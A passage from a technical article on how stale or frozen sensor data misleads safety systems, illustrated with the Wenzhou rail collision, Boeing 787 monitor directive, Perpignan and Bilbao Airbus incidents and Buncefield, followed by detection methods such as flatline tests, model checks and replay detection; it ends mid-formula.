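### Wenzhou: a failed device and a track shown as clear

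Railways commonly detect trains with track circuits. Equipment feeds a small current through the rails of one section of track, and the wheels of a train short-circuit it. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the section appears occupied and trains stop unnecessarily. Engineers call a system fail-safe when its faults lead to a safe state like this one. On 23 July 2011, a fault in the control equipment made an occupied track near the Chinese city of Wenzhou appear clear.

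Li, Tang and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, reconstruct the accident from the official investigation report, government documents and interviews with railway experts. Severe lightning struck the area between 19:27 and 19:34 and caused a fault in the control system. The LKD2-T1 equipment at Wenzhou South station collected information on which sections of track were occupied and set the signals accordingly. According to a summary of the official report in the trade magazine Railway Gazette, a fuse in this equipment had failed. One signal showed a false green, and the equipment apparently stopped detecting trains on the track circuit.

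The dispatcher knew some signals were defective. When train D3115 left Yongjia, the station before Wenzhou South, he told its driver to pass any red signals by sight at less than 20 km/h. The defective signalling then brought the train to a stop on a section where the equipment could not detect it. The driver needed more than seven minutes to override the automatic protection and get moving again. He called the dispatcher six times, the station operator called him three times, and none of the calls connected.

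Meanwhile the dispatcher, whose display showed the track as clear, authorized train D301 to follow. D301's onboard system received no information about the train ahead, so it did not brake automatically. When D3115 finally moved into the next track circuit, it reappeared on the display, and the dispatchers tried to radio D301. Less than a minute later, at 20:30, D301 ran into D3115 at 99 km/h, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

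#### Was the track reading stale?

The false "unoccupied" reading may have been an old one. When the fuse failed, the input circuit could have stopped updating while the control computer kept using the last value it had received. If the section was empty at the time, that value would have been correct until D3115 arrived.

But a failed input could also produce a false clear without old data. If the loss of power made every input read as zero, and the software took zero to mean "unoccupied", the display would have looked the same. Railway Gazette's summary does not distinguish between these explanations. In their narrative of the accident, Li and colleagues say D301 failed to stop because the track circuits had failed, and they do not mention data from before the fault. On this evidence, the stale-reading explanation is a plausible inference.

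The remedy depends on which fault occurred. A staleness monitor could reject an old "unoccupied" reading if its timestamp recorded the time of measurement, but it would accept a newly generated zero. A stricter rule would handle both faults by treating a section as occupied unless the equipment had recently received a positive signal that it was empty.

#### Who knew about the fault

No warning identified the failed equipment as the source of the false clear signal. Li and colleagues list the lack of a proper failure alarm among the factors behind the dispatcher's decision. A red band on his display could mean either that a train was on the section or that the section's track circuit had failed. He told D3115's driver about the red band but did not tell D301's driver. A station technician had noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth, which was falsely showing green.

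Before sending D301, the dispatcher confirmed that the equipment at Yongjia was working normally and asked the crew of a train that had come from Wenzhou South about the track. Neither check revealed the fault. He was on a 12-hour shift, and in the roughly seven minutes between dispatching the two trains he also handled eight others. Wenzhou South was in a special operating mode in which the station operator controlled the area, but the dispatcher could still authorize trains to enter it. He therefore depended on the station operator for information about the equipment there. Li and colleagues add that he believed the system was fail-safe, which would have given him little reason to doubt a display that showed the track as clear.

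They count 112 causal factors and class 64 of them as individual human errors. Several of those errors, including the dispatcher's mistaken picture of the track, resulted at least partly from what the equipment displayed. Classing them as human errors doesn't mean that the best way to prevent them is to change what the people involved do. The equipment's developers could have intervened earlier. Han (2012) reports that the official investigation found the developer had no formal team for the LKD2-T1 and had not assessed it comprehensively. The Ministry of Railways then allowed its installation at Wenzhou South before it had been sufficiently tested. Li and colleagues give the control equipment's safety integrity level as 4, the highest, which requires far more rigorous development than this.

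### The Boeing 787: when the monitor fails

Software that monitors for stale data can itself stop working. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), a binding order from the US aviation regulator, concerns such a monitor on all three models of the Boeing 787. The aircraft's flight-critical data, including airspeed, altitude, attitude (the angle of the nose and wings) and engine readings, travel over a shared network, and a monitor in the central computing system checks the age of the messages. The FAA had received a report that after 51 days of continuous power this check may stop without alerting the crew.

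Losing the check has no effect while the network works normally. Every message is recent, so the displays look the same with or without a monitor. The danger comes when a network switch, a device that forwards messages between computers, fails as well. The aircraft could then route and display erroneous data as valid. The FAA describes several of the possible scenarios as potentially catastrophic and lists these consequences:

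- misleading attitude information for both pilots
- misleading altitude on both pilots' primary flight displays
- misleading airspeed on both primary flight displays with no failure message, together with the loss of the stall warning or the overspeed warning
- misleading operating indications for both engines

A pilot who doubts a reading can normally compare it with the one on the other side of the cockpit, but here both displays could be wrong. The airspeed case is especially serious because the crew could also lose the stall warning, which might otherwise contradict the false reading. The aircraft could then slow towards a stall with a normal speed displayed and no stall warning.

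#### How a hidden fault adds risk

The chance of both failures coinciding depends on how long the monitor has been out of action. If switches fail at a small rate of λ per hour and the monitor has been dead for T hours, the probability that a switch fails during that time is roughly

P ≈ λ × T

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is one failure in 100,000 hours and that an aircraft stays powered for 81 days. The monitor then doesn't work for the last 30 days, or 720 hours, and the probability is about 0.7%. If the monitor had raised an alarm when it failed and a mechanic had restarted the system within two hours, the probability would have been 0.002%. The fault is equally serious in both cases, but a hidden fault lasts longer because nobody has a reason to repair it.

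The FAA required operators to turn the aircraft's power off and on again at intervals given in a Boeing service bulletin. Restarting before day 51 keeps T at zero. The FAA estimated that each restart would take one hour of work and cost $85 per aircraft, or $16,660 for the 196 aircraft on the US register. It issued the directive without asking for public comments because it considered the risk too urgent to wait for them, and made it effective on 7 April 2020. The directive does not describe any flight on which the failures had combined.

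The FAA called the directive an interim action and said it might consider further rules if a final fix became available. Restarting the power avoids the fault without correcting it, and works only if the airline keeps count of the days between restarts. A system could also test its own monitor by regularly sending it a message that is too old and raising an alarm if the monitor accepts it.

#### Why 51 days?

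The FAA did not give a root cause, so any explanation based on the 51-day figure is an inference. One possibility is a counter overflow. Software often tracks time by counting ticks, and the count returns to zero when it passes the counter's limit. A 32-bit counter has 2³² values, so at one tick per millisecond it overflows after 49.7 days, which is too early. At one tick every 1.024 milliseconds it overflows after 50.9 days, which is close to 51. But that tick length is a guess chosen to fit, so the match is weak evidence.

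A counter overflow could defeat a check on a message's age. Suppose a message carries the timestamp 4,294,967,000, just below the counter's maximum, and the counter then returns to zero and reaches 500. A program that subtracts the timestamp from the current count without allowing for the reset may get an age of about minus 4.29 billion ticks. That is below any validity limit, so the program would keep accepting the message as fresh for weeks.

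## Why can redundant sensors fail to expose a frozen one?

A check on message age, like the one in the Boeing 787, accepts a frozen value that arrives in a new message. Engineers therefore often fit several sensors and compare them. The comparison exposes a frozen sensor as long as most of the others still work. If two of three sensors freeze at similar values, the comparison rejects the only one that is still measuring.

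### Voting and median selection

In two-out-of-three voting, the system acts on a yes-or-no signal, such as "tank full", when at least two of three sensors report it. For a continuous quantity, it keeps two readings that lie within a set tolerance of each other and discards the third if it falls outside that tolerance. Median selection sorts the three readings and uses the middle one.

Both methods deal well with a single failure. For example, three sensors might measure an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. If two healthy sensors read 12.0 and 12.3 degrees and the third has frozen at 4.2, the vote discards the 4.2, and the median is 12.0. Even if the frozen sensor read 80 degrees, the median would only move to 12.3.

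Suppose two of three sensors have frozen, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the healthy one reads 12. The frozen pair differ by only 0.4 degrees, so the vote keeps them and discards the 12. The median is 4.2. It would still be 4.2 at a true angle of 20 degrees and would be 3.8 at zero, so it always stays within the range of the two frozen values.

Some systems compare each reading with the average of all three, which is 6.7 degrees here. If both frozen sensors read f and the healthy one reads a higher value x, the average is (2f + x) / 3, and

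distance of the healthy reading from the average = 2(x − f) / 3

distance of each frozen reading from the average = (x − f) / 3

The healthy reading is always twice as far out as the other two, so it reaches any rejection threshold first. With a threshold of 3 degrees, the system would reject the healthy sensor at a true angle of 8.5 degrees. The remaining two would keep agreeing, so comparing them would never raise an alarm.

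### Why sensors freeze together

Redundancy helps most when sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors has a probability p of freezing during a flight, the probability that two freeze by coincidence is about 3p². If p is 1 in 1,000, a million flights would include about 3,000 with one frozen sensor and 3 with two. But suppose one freeze in a hundred is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause acts on two sensors at once. That would add about 30 flights with two frozen sensors, ten times as many as coincidence produces.

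Coincidental freezes would also be easier to notice. One sensor might stop during the climb and another an hour later at a different angle, so all three readings would disagree. A common cause such as cold can stop similar sensors within minutes of each other. In cruise the angle of attack hardly changes over those minutes, so they stop at nearly the same value. Nothing looks wrong until the aircraft manoeuvres and the healthy sensor's reading moves away from the other two.

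A cause shared by several sensors is easier to detect when it affects each one differently. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, examined a flight on which blocked drain holes had kept water in the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. All three airspeed systems gave wrong readings at various times during the take-off and climb. The crew didn't notice the errors, but the aircraft's systems detected them, disconnected the autopilot and raised several alerts.

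### Perpignan, 27 November 2008

XL Airways Germany was about to return an Airbus A320, registered D-AXLA, that it had leased from Air New Zealand. The lease required maintenance, a repaint and a flight to check the aircraft's systems. Two XL pilots took off from Perpignan in southern France with an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit's third seat. About an hour later they lost control during a low-speed check, and the aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people aboard. BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010) presents the French investigators' findings, and Albright (2016) quotes it at length in a case study.

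#### Water in two sensors

An angle-of-attack sensor has a vane outside the fuselage that turns with the airflow. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft with water. The maintenance manual requires tape over the gaps around the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but the workers left them unprotected, and water entered sensors 1 and 2. The aircraft heats the vanes but not the insides of the sensor bodies. At about 32,000 feet the water froze on the bearings, and between 15:04 and 15:06 UTC both vanes stopped, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. (The Flight Safety Foundation gives 3.7 for the second.)

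Both values were normal for cruise. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), two of the BEA's investigators, describe a water test that showed a high-pressure jet can push enough water into a sensor to block it when the water freezes. They also conclude that sensor 3 was still working when the aircraft stalled.

#### What the computers did with the third reading

The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, explains how the flight-control computers compare the sensors on an A321, a longer aircraft of the same family. Each sensor feeds its own air data unit. The computers average the three angles and reject any unit whose value is too far from the average. As long as they accept units 1 and 2, they use only those two in their calculations and the third only for comparison. If D-AXLA's computers worked the same way, which seems likely,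 the healthy sensor did not affect their calculations, whether or not they rejected it.

Those calculations controlled the aircraft's protection against stalling. In the usual mode, which Airbus calls normal law, as the angle of attack rises, the computers first stop the automatic trim from raising the nose further and retract the speed brakes. At a higher angle they apply full thrust, and if the pilot still holds the stick fully back, they keep the angle just below the stall. On D-AXLA the measured angle never rose, so none of this happened. The aircraft remained in normal law, although losing two air data units would ordinarily have switched it to a mode with fewer protections.

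The frozen readings also corrupted the limit speeds on the pilots' displays. In level flight, lift is roughly proportional to V² × A, where V is the airspeed and A is the angle of attack measured from the angle at which the wing gives no lift. Lift has to equal weight, so the speed at which the aircraft will reach a limiting angle A_lim is

V_lim = V × √(A / A_lim)

Suppose A is 4 degrees at 200 knots and the limit is 16 degrees, so V_lim is 100 knots. If the aircraft slows to 100 knots, A rises to 16 degrees and the formula still gives 100 knots. But if A is frozen at 4 degrees, the formula gives 50 knots. The displayed limit falls as the aircraft slows, so the aircraft never reaches it. The BEA found this pattern on D-AXLA, whose displayed limits were too low and proportional to airspeed.

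#### What the crew could have noticed

No alarm signalled the blockage. Sensor 1 serves the captain's instruments and sensor 2 serves the copilot's, so comparing the two sides of the cockpit would have shown them in agreement. Pilots of this aircraft don't fly by angle of attack, so they were even less likely to notice a stuck value.

A different comparison detected a problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the two results diverged, the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight) appeared on a cockpit control unit. The crew missed it. Because the message referred only to weight, a pilot who saw it might still not have suspected the sensors.

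D-AXLA's pilots had a better opportunity to notice the frozen sensors during the low-speed check itself. A passage from the BEA's report, discussed on a pilots' forum (NigelOnDraft and vilas, 2015), describes an Airbus test manual for aircraft in service. Under the manual's procedure, the crew stabilizes the speed before a low-speed check, records all three angles of attack, and compares them with the aircraft's attitude. Nothing in the BEA's account of the flight suggests that the pilots did this. At low speed, the comparison would probably have shown two readings near 4 degrees and a much higher third.

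#### The low-speed check

Air New Zealand had based the programme of checks on one Airbus uses with test crews. None of the three pilots had trained for such flights. Air traffic control had refused their request to perform manoeuvres in ordinary airspace, so they were fitting checks in where they could.

Airbus's manual sets 10,000 feet as the minimum altitude for the low-speed check and requires crews to brief the minimum speeds beforehand. Crews must also allow for a failure of the system under test and decide in advance how they will stop the check. D-AXLA's crew began the check at about 4,000 feet, during an approach. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot told him to "come right back to alpha floor activation", the point at which full thrust should come on.

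The captain levelled off at 3,000 feet and let the speed fall. The protections should have stopped the aircraft from slowing below 107 knots, but seven seconds after reaching that speed it had slowed to 99 knots, and the stall warning sounded. Sensor 3 triggered the warning, which was a separate function and still used the one reading that the protections ignored.

The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, the standard response. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. With working sensors, the computers would have limited that movement. The flight controls then switched to a mode without automatic trim, and nobody reacted to a message to trim by hand. The stabilizer and the engines pitched the nose up to 57 degrees. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

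The BEA attributes the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration, while the blocked sensors kept the protections from working. It is right to emphasize the crew's part, because they relied on the protection to end a test of that same protection. Stopping at the published minimum speed would have kept them out of the stall, and at 14,000 feet, where Airbus performs the check, they would have had much more height to recover. On an ordinary flight, the sensors might have thawed during the descent without anyone noticing they had frozen. But an airline crew that approached a stall before then would have lacked the same protection without having chosen to test it.

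### A false protection over Spain

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people aboard. The angle that triggers stall protection decreases as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. When it fell to 4.2 degrees, the computers activated the protection as if the aircraft were close to a stall. They pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the commander levelled it with the stick fully back.

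About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3, the only healthy one. The fault display also listed sensor 3. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary. The crew did so, without effect, and switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the angle readings and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. Nearly an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2. The flight controls left normal law, the false protection ended, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely.

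#### What changed

The BEA's four recommendations after the Perpignan accident concerned non-revenue flights, equipment qualification, changes between flight-control modes, and recovery from an approaching stall. David and Sartorius report that the European regulator, EASA, issued a safety bulletin on functional check flights two years after the accident. Neither the recommendations nor the bulletin was about how the computers compared the three sensors.

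The 2014 incident led to more direct changes. Within five weeks Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, which deliberately disables the protection, and EASA made it mandatory. A later EASA directive covered replacement of the sensors throughout the A320 family. The FAA ordered airlines to replace certain sensors and to inspect and test the heating of others. It separately required new flight-control computers with monitoring designed to detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Better monitoring was a sensible addition because an examination of the A321's sensors had found no contamination or defect to explain the blockage, so replacing the hardware alone would have meant relying on an unconfirmed cause.

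### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Several safeguards can also depend on one sensor. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, a single gauge supplied both the level display and three alarms for Tank 912, which held petrol. A pipeline had been filling the 6-million-litre tank since the previous evening when the gauge stuck at 03:05, according to *Buncefield*, the official report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards. The displayed level stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in.

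The three alarms were set at successively higher levels, but each compared its threshold with the same stuck reading, so none could sound. Supervisors normally relied on these alarms to know when to act. The petrol overflowed at 05:37. For most of the time between the gauge sticking and the overflow, the pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres per hour. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres could have entered the tank, nearly a quarter of its capacity. A vapour cloud formed and exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

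#### The separate switch

The tank also had a high-level switch that didn't use the gauge. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a weight, which would sound an alarm and close the valves. Staff could test the alarm circuit without filling the tank by raising a lever on the switch, which simulated a full tank. The lever's lowered position was meant for tanks with low-level alarms, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch.

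A padlock should have held the lever in its middle, working position. The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and installed the switch without it. Staff could raise the lever, confirm that the alarm worked, and then leave the lever in the position that disabled the switch, or where it could drop into that position. The control room would have no indication that the switch no longer worked. The manufacturer later added a pin to stop the lever from dropping below the middle position.

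#### Fourteen earlier warnings

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell. Nobody established the cause. Staff didn't consistently record the faults, so the operations manager didn't know how often they occurred.

The depot relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and supervisors relied more on the gauges when switches were out of action. In April 2004 managers knew that Tank 912's previous switch had failed, but they kept using the tank for about three months before a replacement arrived.

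The flow rate in that pipeline could have exposed the stuck gauge, but the supervisors had no access to it. The gauging system could also compare a tank's intended filling with the movement of its level, but according to a paper published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, staff had not set up this function correctly for Tank 912. The Competent Authority describes an alarm for unexpectedly static readings as a feature of later versions of the system, so the installed function may have been more limited. HSE's *Buncefield response* describes the guidance that regulators and industry produced after the accident on all 25 of the investigation board's recommendations for the design and operation of fuel depots.

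### When is a second source independent?

Two readings count as independent only if one event is unlikely to make both wrong. An engineer can examine four places where they might be connected:

| What the sources may share | How sharing can hide a failure |
|---|---|
| A sensor | Buncefield's display and three alarms all used one tank gauge |
| A power supply | A failed fuse, like the one in the Wenzhou signalling equipment, can cut off every input that depends on it |
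| A data path | TenneT's main and backup values agreed because its equipment copied both from one frozen signal |
| A cause of failure | One rinse let water into two of D-AXLA's sensors, each with its own air data unit |

Wiring diagrams should reveal most connections of the first three kinds. A shared cause of failure is harder to find because it may lie in the weather or in someone's work. Buncefield's switch had its own sensor and its own route to the valves, but the contractor that installed it also maintained the gauge, and site management failed to follow up faults in either. An engineer can look for such causes by starting from an event, such as a rinse, a cold night or a contractor's mistake, and asking which readings would stay accurate.

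Even an independent reading does little good if the system discards it. D-AXLA's third sensor was working, but the protections would have used it only if the computers had rejected one of the other two. Voting is still a reasonable basis for automatic control. Among the million imaginary flights above, the majority would be wrong in only about 1% of those with a frozen sensor. The system can act on the majority and still report the disagreement, with all three values, instead of declaring the odd one faulty. On the A321, technicians used those values to find the frozen pair after the fault message had identified the wrong sensor.

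## How can a system detect stale data?

Software can automate the kind of check the technicians made on the A321's readings, but no single check catches every stale value. Some checks test how and when a message arrived, and others test whether its value is believable. A controller that may face deliberate replay can also vary its own commands slightly and check for the response.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
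|---|---|---|
| Timestamp with an age limit | Delayed and held values, and replayed messages with their original timestamps | Frozen values, and extrapolated or replayed values with new timestamps |
| Sequence counter | Held values, and replayed messages with their original numbers | Frozen and extrapolated values, and messages that are all equally late |
| Heartbeat and timeout | Held values, after a link or a sender fails | The other four forms, if messages keep arriving on schedule |
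| Validity flag | Held or extrapolated values, if the device that produces them sets the flag | Frozen and replayed values |
| Flatline test | Frozen and held values | Delayed, extrapolated and replayed values |
| Model check | All five forms, once the error exceeds a tolerance | Small errors, and errors that the model shares |
| Watermark | Replayed, frozen, held and delayed values | Extrapolated values that already allow for the controller's commands |

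### Timestamps, counters and heartbeats

The most direct check compares a reading's age with the validity limit. It has to run on a timer, because a program that calculates the age only when a message arrives will stop checking when messages stop, and so won't detect that the last value has gone stale.

Any disagreement between the sender's clock and the receiver's enters the calculated age:

calculated age = true age + (receiver's clock − sender's clock)

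Suppose the limit is 10 s and the sender's clock is 3 s fast. A 12-second-old reading then appears to be 9 s old, and the receiver accepts it. If the clocks never differ by more than 3 s, an engineer can prevent this by accepting only calculated ages up to 7 s. But when the sender's clock is slow, the receiver will then reject some readings that are little more than 4 s old. Such a margin is too large for a fast process. For the vehicle controller with a 0.1 s limit, clocks that might differ by 0.1 s would reduce the highest acceptable calculated age to zero.

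A receiver therefore needs information about the accuracy of the sender's clock. IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in electrical substations, includes this with each timestamp. IEC (2020) defines a flag for a clock that is no longer synchronized to an outside source, and a separate accuracy figure. When a clock loses its source and continues on its own, the flag stays off until the error may exceed one second. A receiver that can tolerate only a smaller error has to read the accuracy figure too. This figure gives the number of reliable binary digits in the fraction of a second, with ten digits corresponding to about a millisecond.

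A sequence counter doesn't need a clock. The sender numbers its messages, so a gap reveals a lost message and a repeated or lower number reveals an old one. But a counter can't detect a constant delay, because messages that all arrive eight seconds late still arrive in order. The numbers also repeat. An 8-bit counter has 256 values, so at ten messages per second it starts again every 25.6 s, and a message from 25.6 s ago has the same number as the one the receiver expects.

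A heartbeat is a message that a device sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. If none arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the receiver raises an alarm. Heartbeats are especially important for equipment that reports only changes, because without them a dead line looks like a steady measurement, as it did in January 2019. If each message takes 0.2 s to arrive and the timeout is 3 s, the last value is 3.2 s old when the alarm sounds, and the validity limit has to allow for that.

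A heartbeat proves only that the part of the device sending it is working. The manual for a substation protection relay, on ManualsLib, describes a "communication valid" output that switches off when the sending device fails completely and its messages stop. If only the measuring part failed and the device kept transmitting, the output would presumably stay on.

A frozen sensor passes all of these checks. When a tank gauge sticks, its electronics still sample it every second, attach the current time and the next sequence number, and send the result on schedule. The timestamp gives the correct sampling time, but the reading no longer depends on the level in the tank. An extrapolated value can also pass if the device stamps it with the time of the calculation instead of that of the last real measurement.

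### How two standards mark old data

A sender that detects that its data are old can set a validity flag. In IEC 61850, each value carries a quality field that classes it as good, questionable or invalid, with more detailed markers for the reason. One of these markers, "oldData", means that no update has arrived within a specific interval, so the quantity may have changed since then. An engineer can set the interval through an "allowed-age" attribute, which the standard defines. LF Energy's *Quality information*, a guide from an open-source foundation for power systems, includes the standard's note that this marker is set when equipment stops sending data.

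The marker also covers deliberate freezes. To keep the last good value, an operator may block updates to an input before switching off its power supply. The standard then requires both "operatorBlocked" and "oldData" to be true. If an automatic function freezes the input, only "oldData" applies.

In OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices and software, a server sends each value with a status code whose severity is Good, Uncertain or Bad. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* includes "Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable", for a server that has lost contact with the source and is returning the last good value. The accompanying server timestamp shows when the server last checked the connection, but the time the value was last known to be true is no longer available. The client (the program that receives the value) can therefore detect that the value may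 be stale, but can't determine how old it is.

A similar code, "Uncertain_LastUsableValue", means that whatever was updating the value has stopped doing so, for example because somebody removed the link between two variables. It is not a general code for stale data, which the standard leaves the client to detect by examining the timestamps.

Neither the source timestamp nor the server timestamp directly gives the time of measurement. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, the source timestamp should show when the value or its status last changed, and the server timestamp shows when the server received the value or when the value was last known to be accurate. In the standard's example, a device checks a quantity every 0.5 s and last sent an update three minutes ago. While the connection is good, the server renews its own timestamp every 0.5 s, because the absence of a message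 means the value hasn't changed. A client that applies a one-minute limit to the source timestamp would reject this value even though it is still good. Applying the limit to the server timestamp would avoid this, but the client would then depend on the server to detect a broken connection.

Converters between old and new equipment can make it even harder to tell how old data is. The OPC Foundation's *A.3.2.4 Timestamp* describes a converter in the standard that lets newer clients read older servers. It sets the server timestamp to the current time at the start of every read, however old the data is. The OPC Foundation's *A.4.3.4 Timestamp* describes a converter that lets older clients read newer servers. It passes on the source timestamp if there is one and the server timestamp if not. The older client receives only one time and has no obvious way to tell which one it is.

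Flags can also be lost when data passes between devices. UCAIug's *Propagation of detailQual*, a page from the issue tracker of a users' group for IEC 61850, records that a technical report on the standard told designers not to pass the detailed quality markers on to calculated values. In 2023 a working group softened this to "typically not propagated", after a committee asked for an exception for one kind of calculated measurement. A value calculated from an old input can therefore arrive without the marker showing that the input was old. The summary of iTeh Standards' *EN 62361-2* (2013) describes a standard for translating quality codes between protocols, intended partly to document where information is lost.

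Both standards have a more basic weakness in that they default to the favourable status. In IEC 61850, "oldData" is false if the device doesn't support the marker. In OPC UA, a server that doesn't support status information must return Good. An engineer who sees a good status on every value should therefore find out whether the system is actually checking the data. OPC UA does require every client to check the severity before using a value, and such an explicit rule might have helped the makers of the Royal Majesty's equipment.

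### The flatline test

A frozen value gives itself away by not changing. A flatline test looks for this with one stored reference value and a count:

1. Store the first reading as the reference r and set the count c to 0.
2. Compare each new reading x with r. If |x − r| ≤ b, where b is half the width of a narrow band, add 1 to c.
3. Otherwise, make x the new reference and set c back to 0.
4. When c reaches a limit N, mark the signal as suspect.

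A stuck float can still produce slightly different numbers if its electronics are noisy, so the band should be wider than that noise and narrower than the normal variation of the process. The test compares x with r, instead of with the previous reading, so that it doesn't mistake a slow, steady rise for a flat line.

Commercial software offers similar functions. AVEVA's *Frozen check* (2024), the documentation for a measurement program, describes a test that compares the latest reading with the reading n scans earlier, using a percentage tolerance. If the test is positive, the program raises an alarm and records an event but continues processing, so the alarm alone doesn't keep a frozen value out of later calculations.

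The difficult choice is N. Suppose the software samples a healthy signal once a second, and each reading repeats the previous one with probability p, independently of what came before. A run of repeats can begin only after a change, which has probability 1 − p, and the run reaches N repeats with probability p^N. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

false alarms per day ≈ 86,400 × (1 − p) × p^N

With p = 0.9 and N = 100, this comes to about 0.23 false alarms a day, or one every four days. With N = 200, it falls to about six per million days, or one in roughly 450 years, but a real freeze goes unmarked for 200 seconds instead of 100. N = 100 might be tolerable for a single signal, but a plant with 1,000 such signals would get 230 false alarms a day, and its operators would soon ignore them.

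The validity limit favours a shorter test. The thermostat in the first section can use a reading for 50 s, so a test that takes 100 s to detect a freeze leaves it acting on a stale value for up to 50 s.

This arithmetic assumes that repeats are independent, which is often untrue of steady processes. A signal may change every few seconds during the day and hardly at all at night. If p rises to 0.99 at night, a limit of 100 repeats produces false alarms at a rate of 316 a day, and doubling the limit only reduces that to 116. Returning to 0.23 a day requires a limit of about 820 repeats, or nearly 14 minutes. Even that limit is too low for a tank with all its valves closed, which can give the same reading for hours.

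Long flat stretches come in clusters, so the average repeat rate is a poor guide to N. The longest flat stretches in records from a healthy sensor are a better guide. An engineer with some knowledge of the process can also run the test only when the quantity should be changing, for example while a pump is filling the tank.

### Comparing the reading with a prediction

A model check uses such knowledge directly. It calculates what a reading should be from other measurements and raises an alarm if the two differ by too much. For a tank, the calculation is a mass balance:

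expected change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / tank area

Suppose a tank has an area of 100 m², an inflow of 60 m³ per hour and an outflow of 10 m³ per hour, so its level should rise by 50 cm per hour. The level gauge is accurate to 1 cm, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by 2 cm. The flow meters together can be wrong by 2 m³ per hour, which adds another 2 cm of error for every hour. If the software compares the expected and measured changes over windows of up to an hour, they will differ by at most 4 cm when the instruments are working properly. With the alarm set at 5 cm, a stuck gauge triggers it after about six minutes.

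Detection time depends on how fast the tank is filling. If inflow exceeds outflow by only 3 m³ per hour, the expected rise over an hour is 3 cm, and a stuck gauge may never cause an alarm even though the tank gains 72 cm in a day. Better flow meters would fix this, as would a second level gauge that works on a different principle. A longer window alone won't, because the error from the flow meters accumulates too.

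At Buncefield, petrol flowed into the 6,000 m³ tank at 550 m³ per hour, adding 1% of the tank's capacity every six or seven minutes. A mass balance with a 2% tolerance would have exposed the stuck gauge about 13 minutes after it stuck, more than two hours before the petrol overflowed.

Unlike the flatline test, a model check also works on stale values that keep changing, such as a delayed level reading, a dead-reckoned position or a replayed recording. But it can't distinguish a bad measurement from a bad prediction, since a failed flow meter and a stuck gauge produce the same disagreement. The prediction also has to use different data from the value it checks, which was not the case for the Royal Majesty's position alarm.

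### What the European grid operators adopted

By April 2021 the grid operators of continental Europe had combined most of these methods. ENTSO-E lists the following among the practices they developed to prevent another frozen measurement from misleading a controller:

- The first and second values for each measurement come from different sources and travel by different paths. An alarm sounds if they differ by more than a set amount.
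- If a cross-border measurement changes by less than a threshold over a period of, for instance, one minute, the software reports a possible freeze.
- A state estimator, a program that calculates the flows in the network from many measurements at once, produces an expected value for each reading. The software can mark a reading that disagrees as suspicious and exclude it from the controller.
- The flows on all the lines at a substation have to add up to zero, since power that enters must also leave. If they don't, an operator looks for a faulty measurement.
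- Operators monitor the quality codes on measurements and check all cross-border lines by hand every day.

The one-minute flatline test would probably have caught the 2019 freeze soonest, since the export reading never changed. The substation sum is less certain to work. If all of a substation's measurements travel over one link and that link fails, they freeze together and still add up to zero.

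The operators also added a grid-wide alarm, which works even when nobody knows whose data are wrong. It uses clocks that run on grid frequency and count fifty cycles as one second. When the frequency is low, these clocks fall behind, so small deviations accumulate as clock error. The alarm goes off when this error changes by more than 6 seconds in 4 hours, which means an average deviation of about 20 mHz. The earlier procedure started at 50 mHz. In January 2019 the average deviation was 30 mHz, at which the clocks would have lost 6 seconds in 2.8 hours. The operators took more than 20 hours to notice.

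Amprion and Swissgrid calculate the clock error by different methods, so a fault in one calculation won't stop both from raising an alert. They confirm by phone that a deviation is real before they alert the other operators. If the two can't find the source of the deviation, every operator works through a checklist.

ENTSO-E said it was confident that a deviation could no longer persist for long without detection. The clock alarm makes this plausible for deviations above about 20 mHz, equivalent to an error of around 600 MW, but a smaller error from frozen data could still persist. As preventive measures, individual operators were still changing their systems, and automatic checks of border values on their shared data platform were due in mid-2021.

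### Testing for deliberate replay

The hardest stale data to detect is a recording that somebody plays back on purpose. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) reports that Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop, so that neither the alarm software nor the control room noticed. A system could detect a loop this short by checking for repetition, because real sensor noise doesn't repeat exactly every 21 seconds. A recording long enough not to repeat would pass that check, and it would also pass a flatline test because its values are genuine and vary normally.

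A model check may fail too. Many controllers use a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from the previous estimate and the latest command, then corrects the estimate when the measurement arrives. The difference between measurement and prediction is the residual. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey, describe a common test that adds up the residuals z over the last T samples:

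g = Σ zᵀ P⁻¹ z

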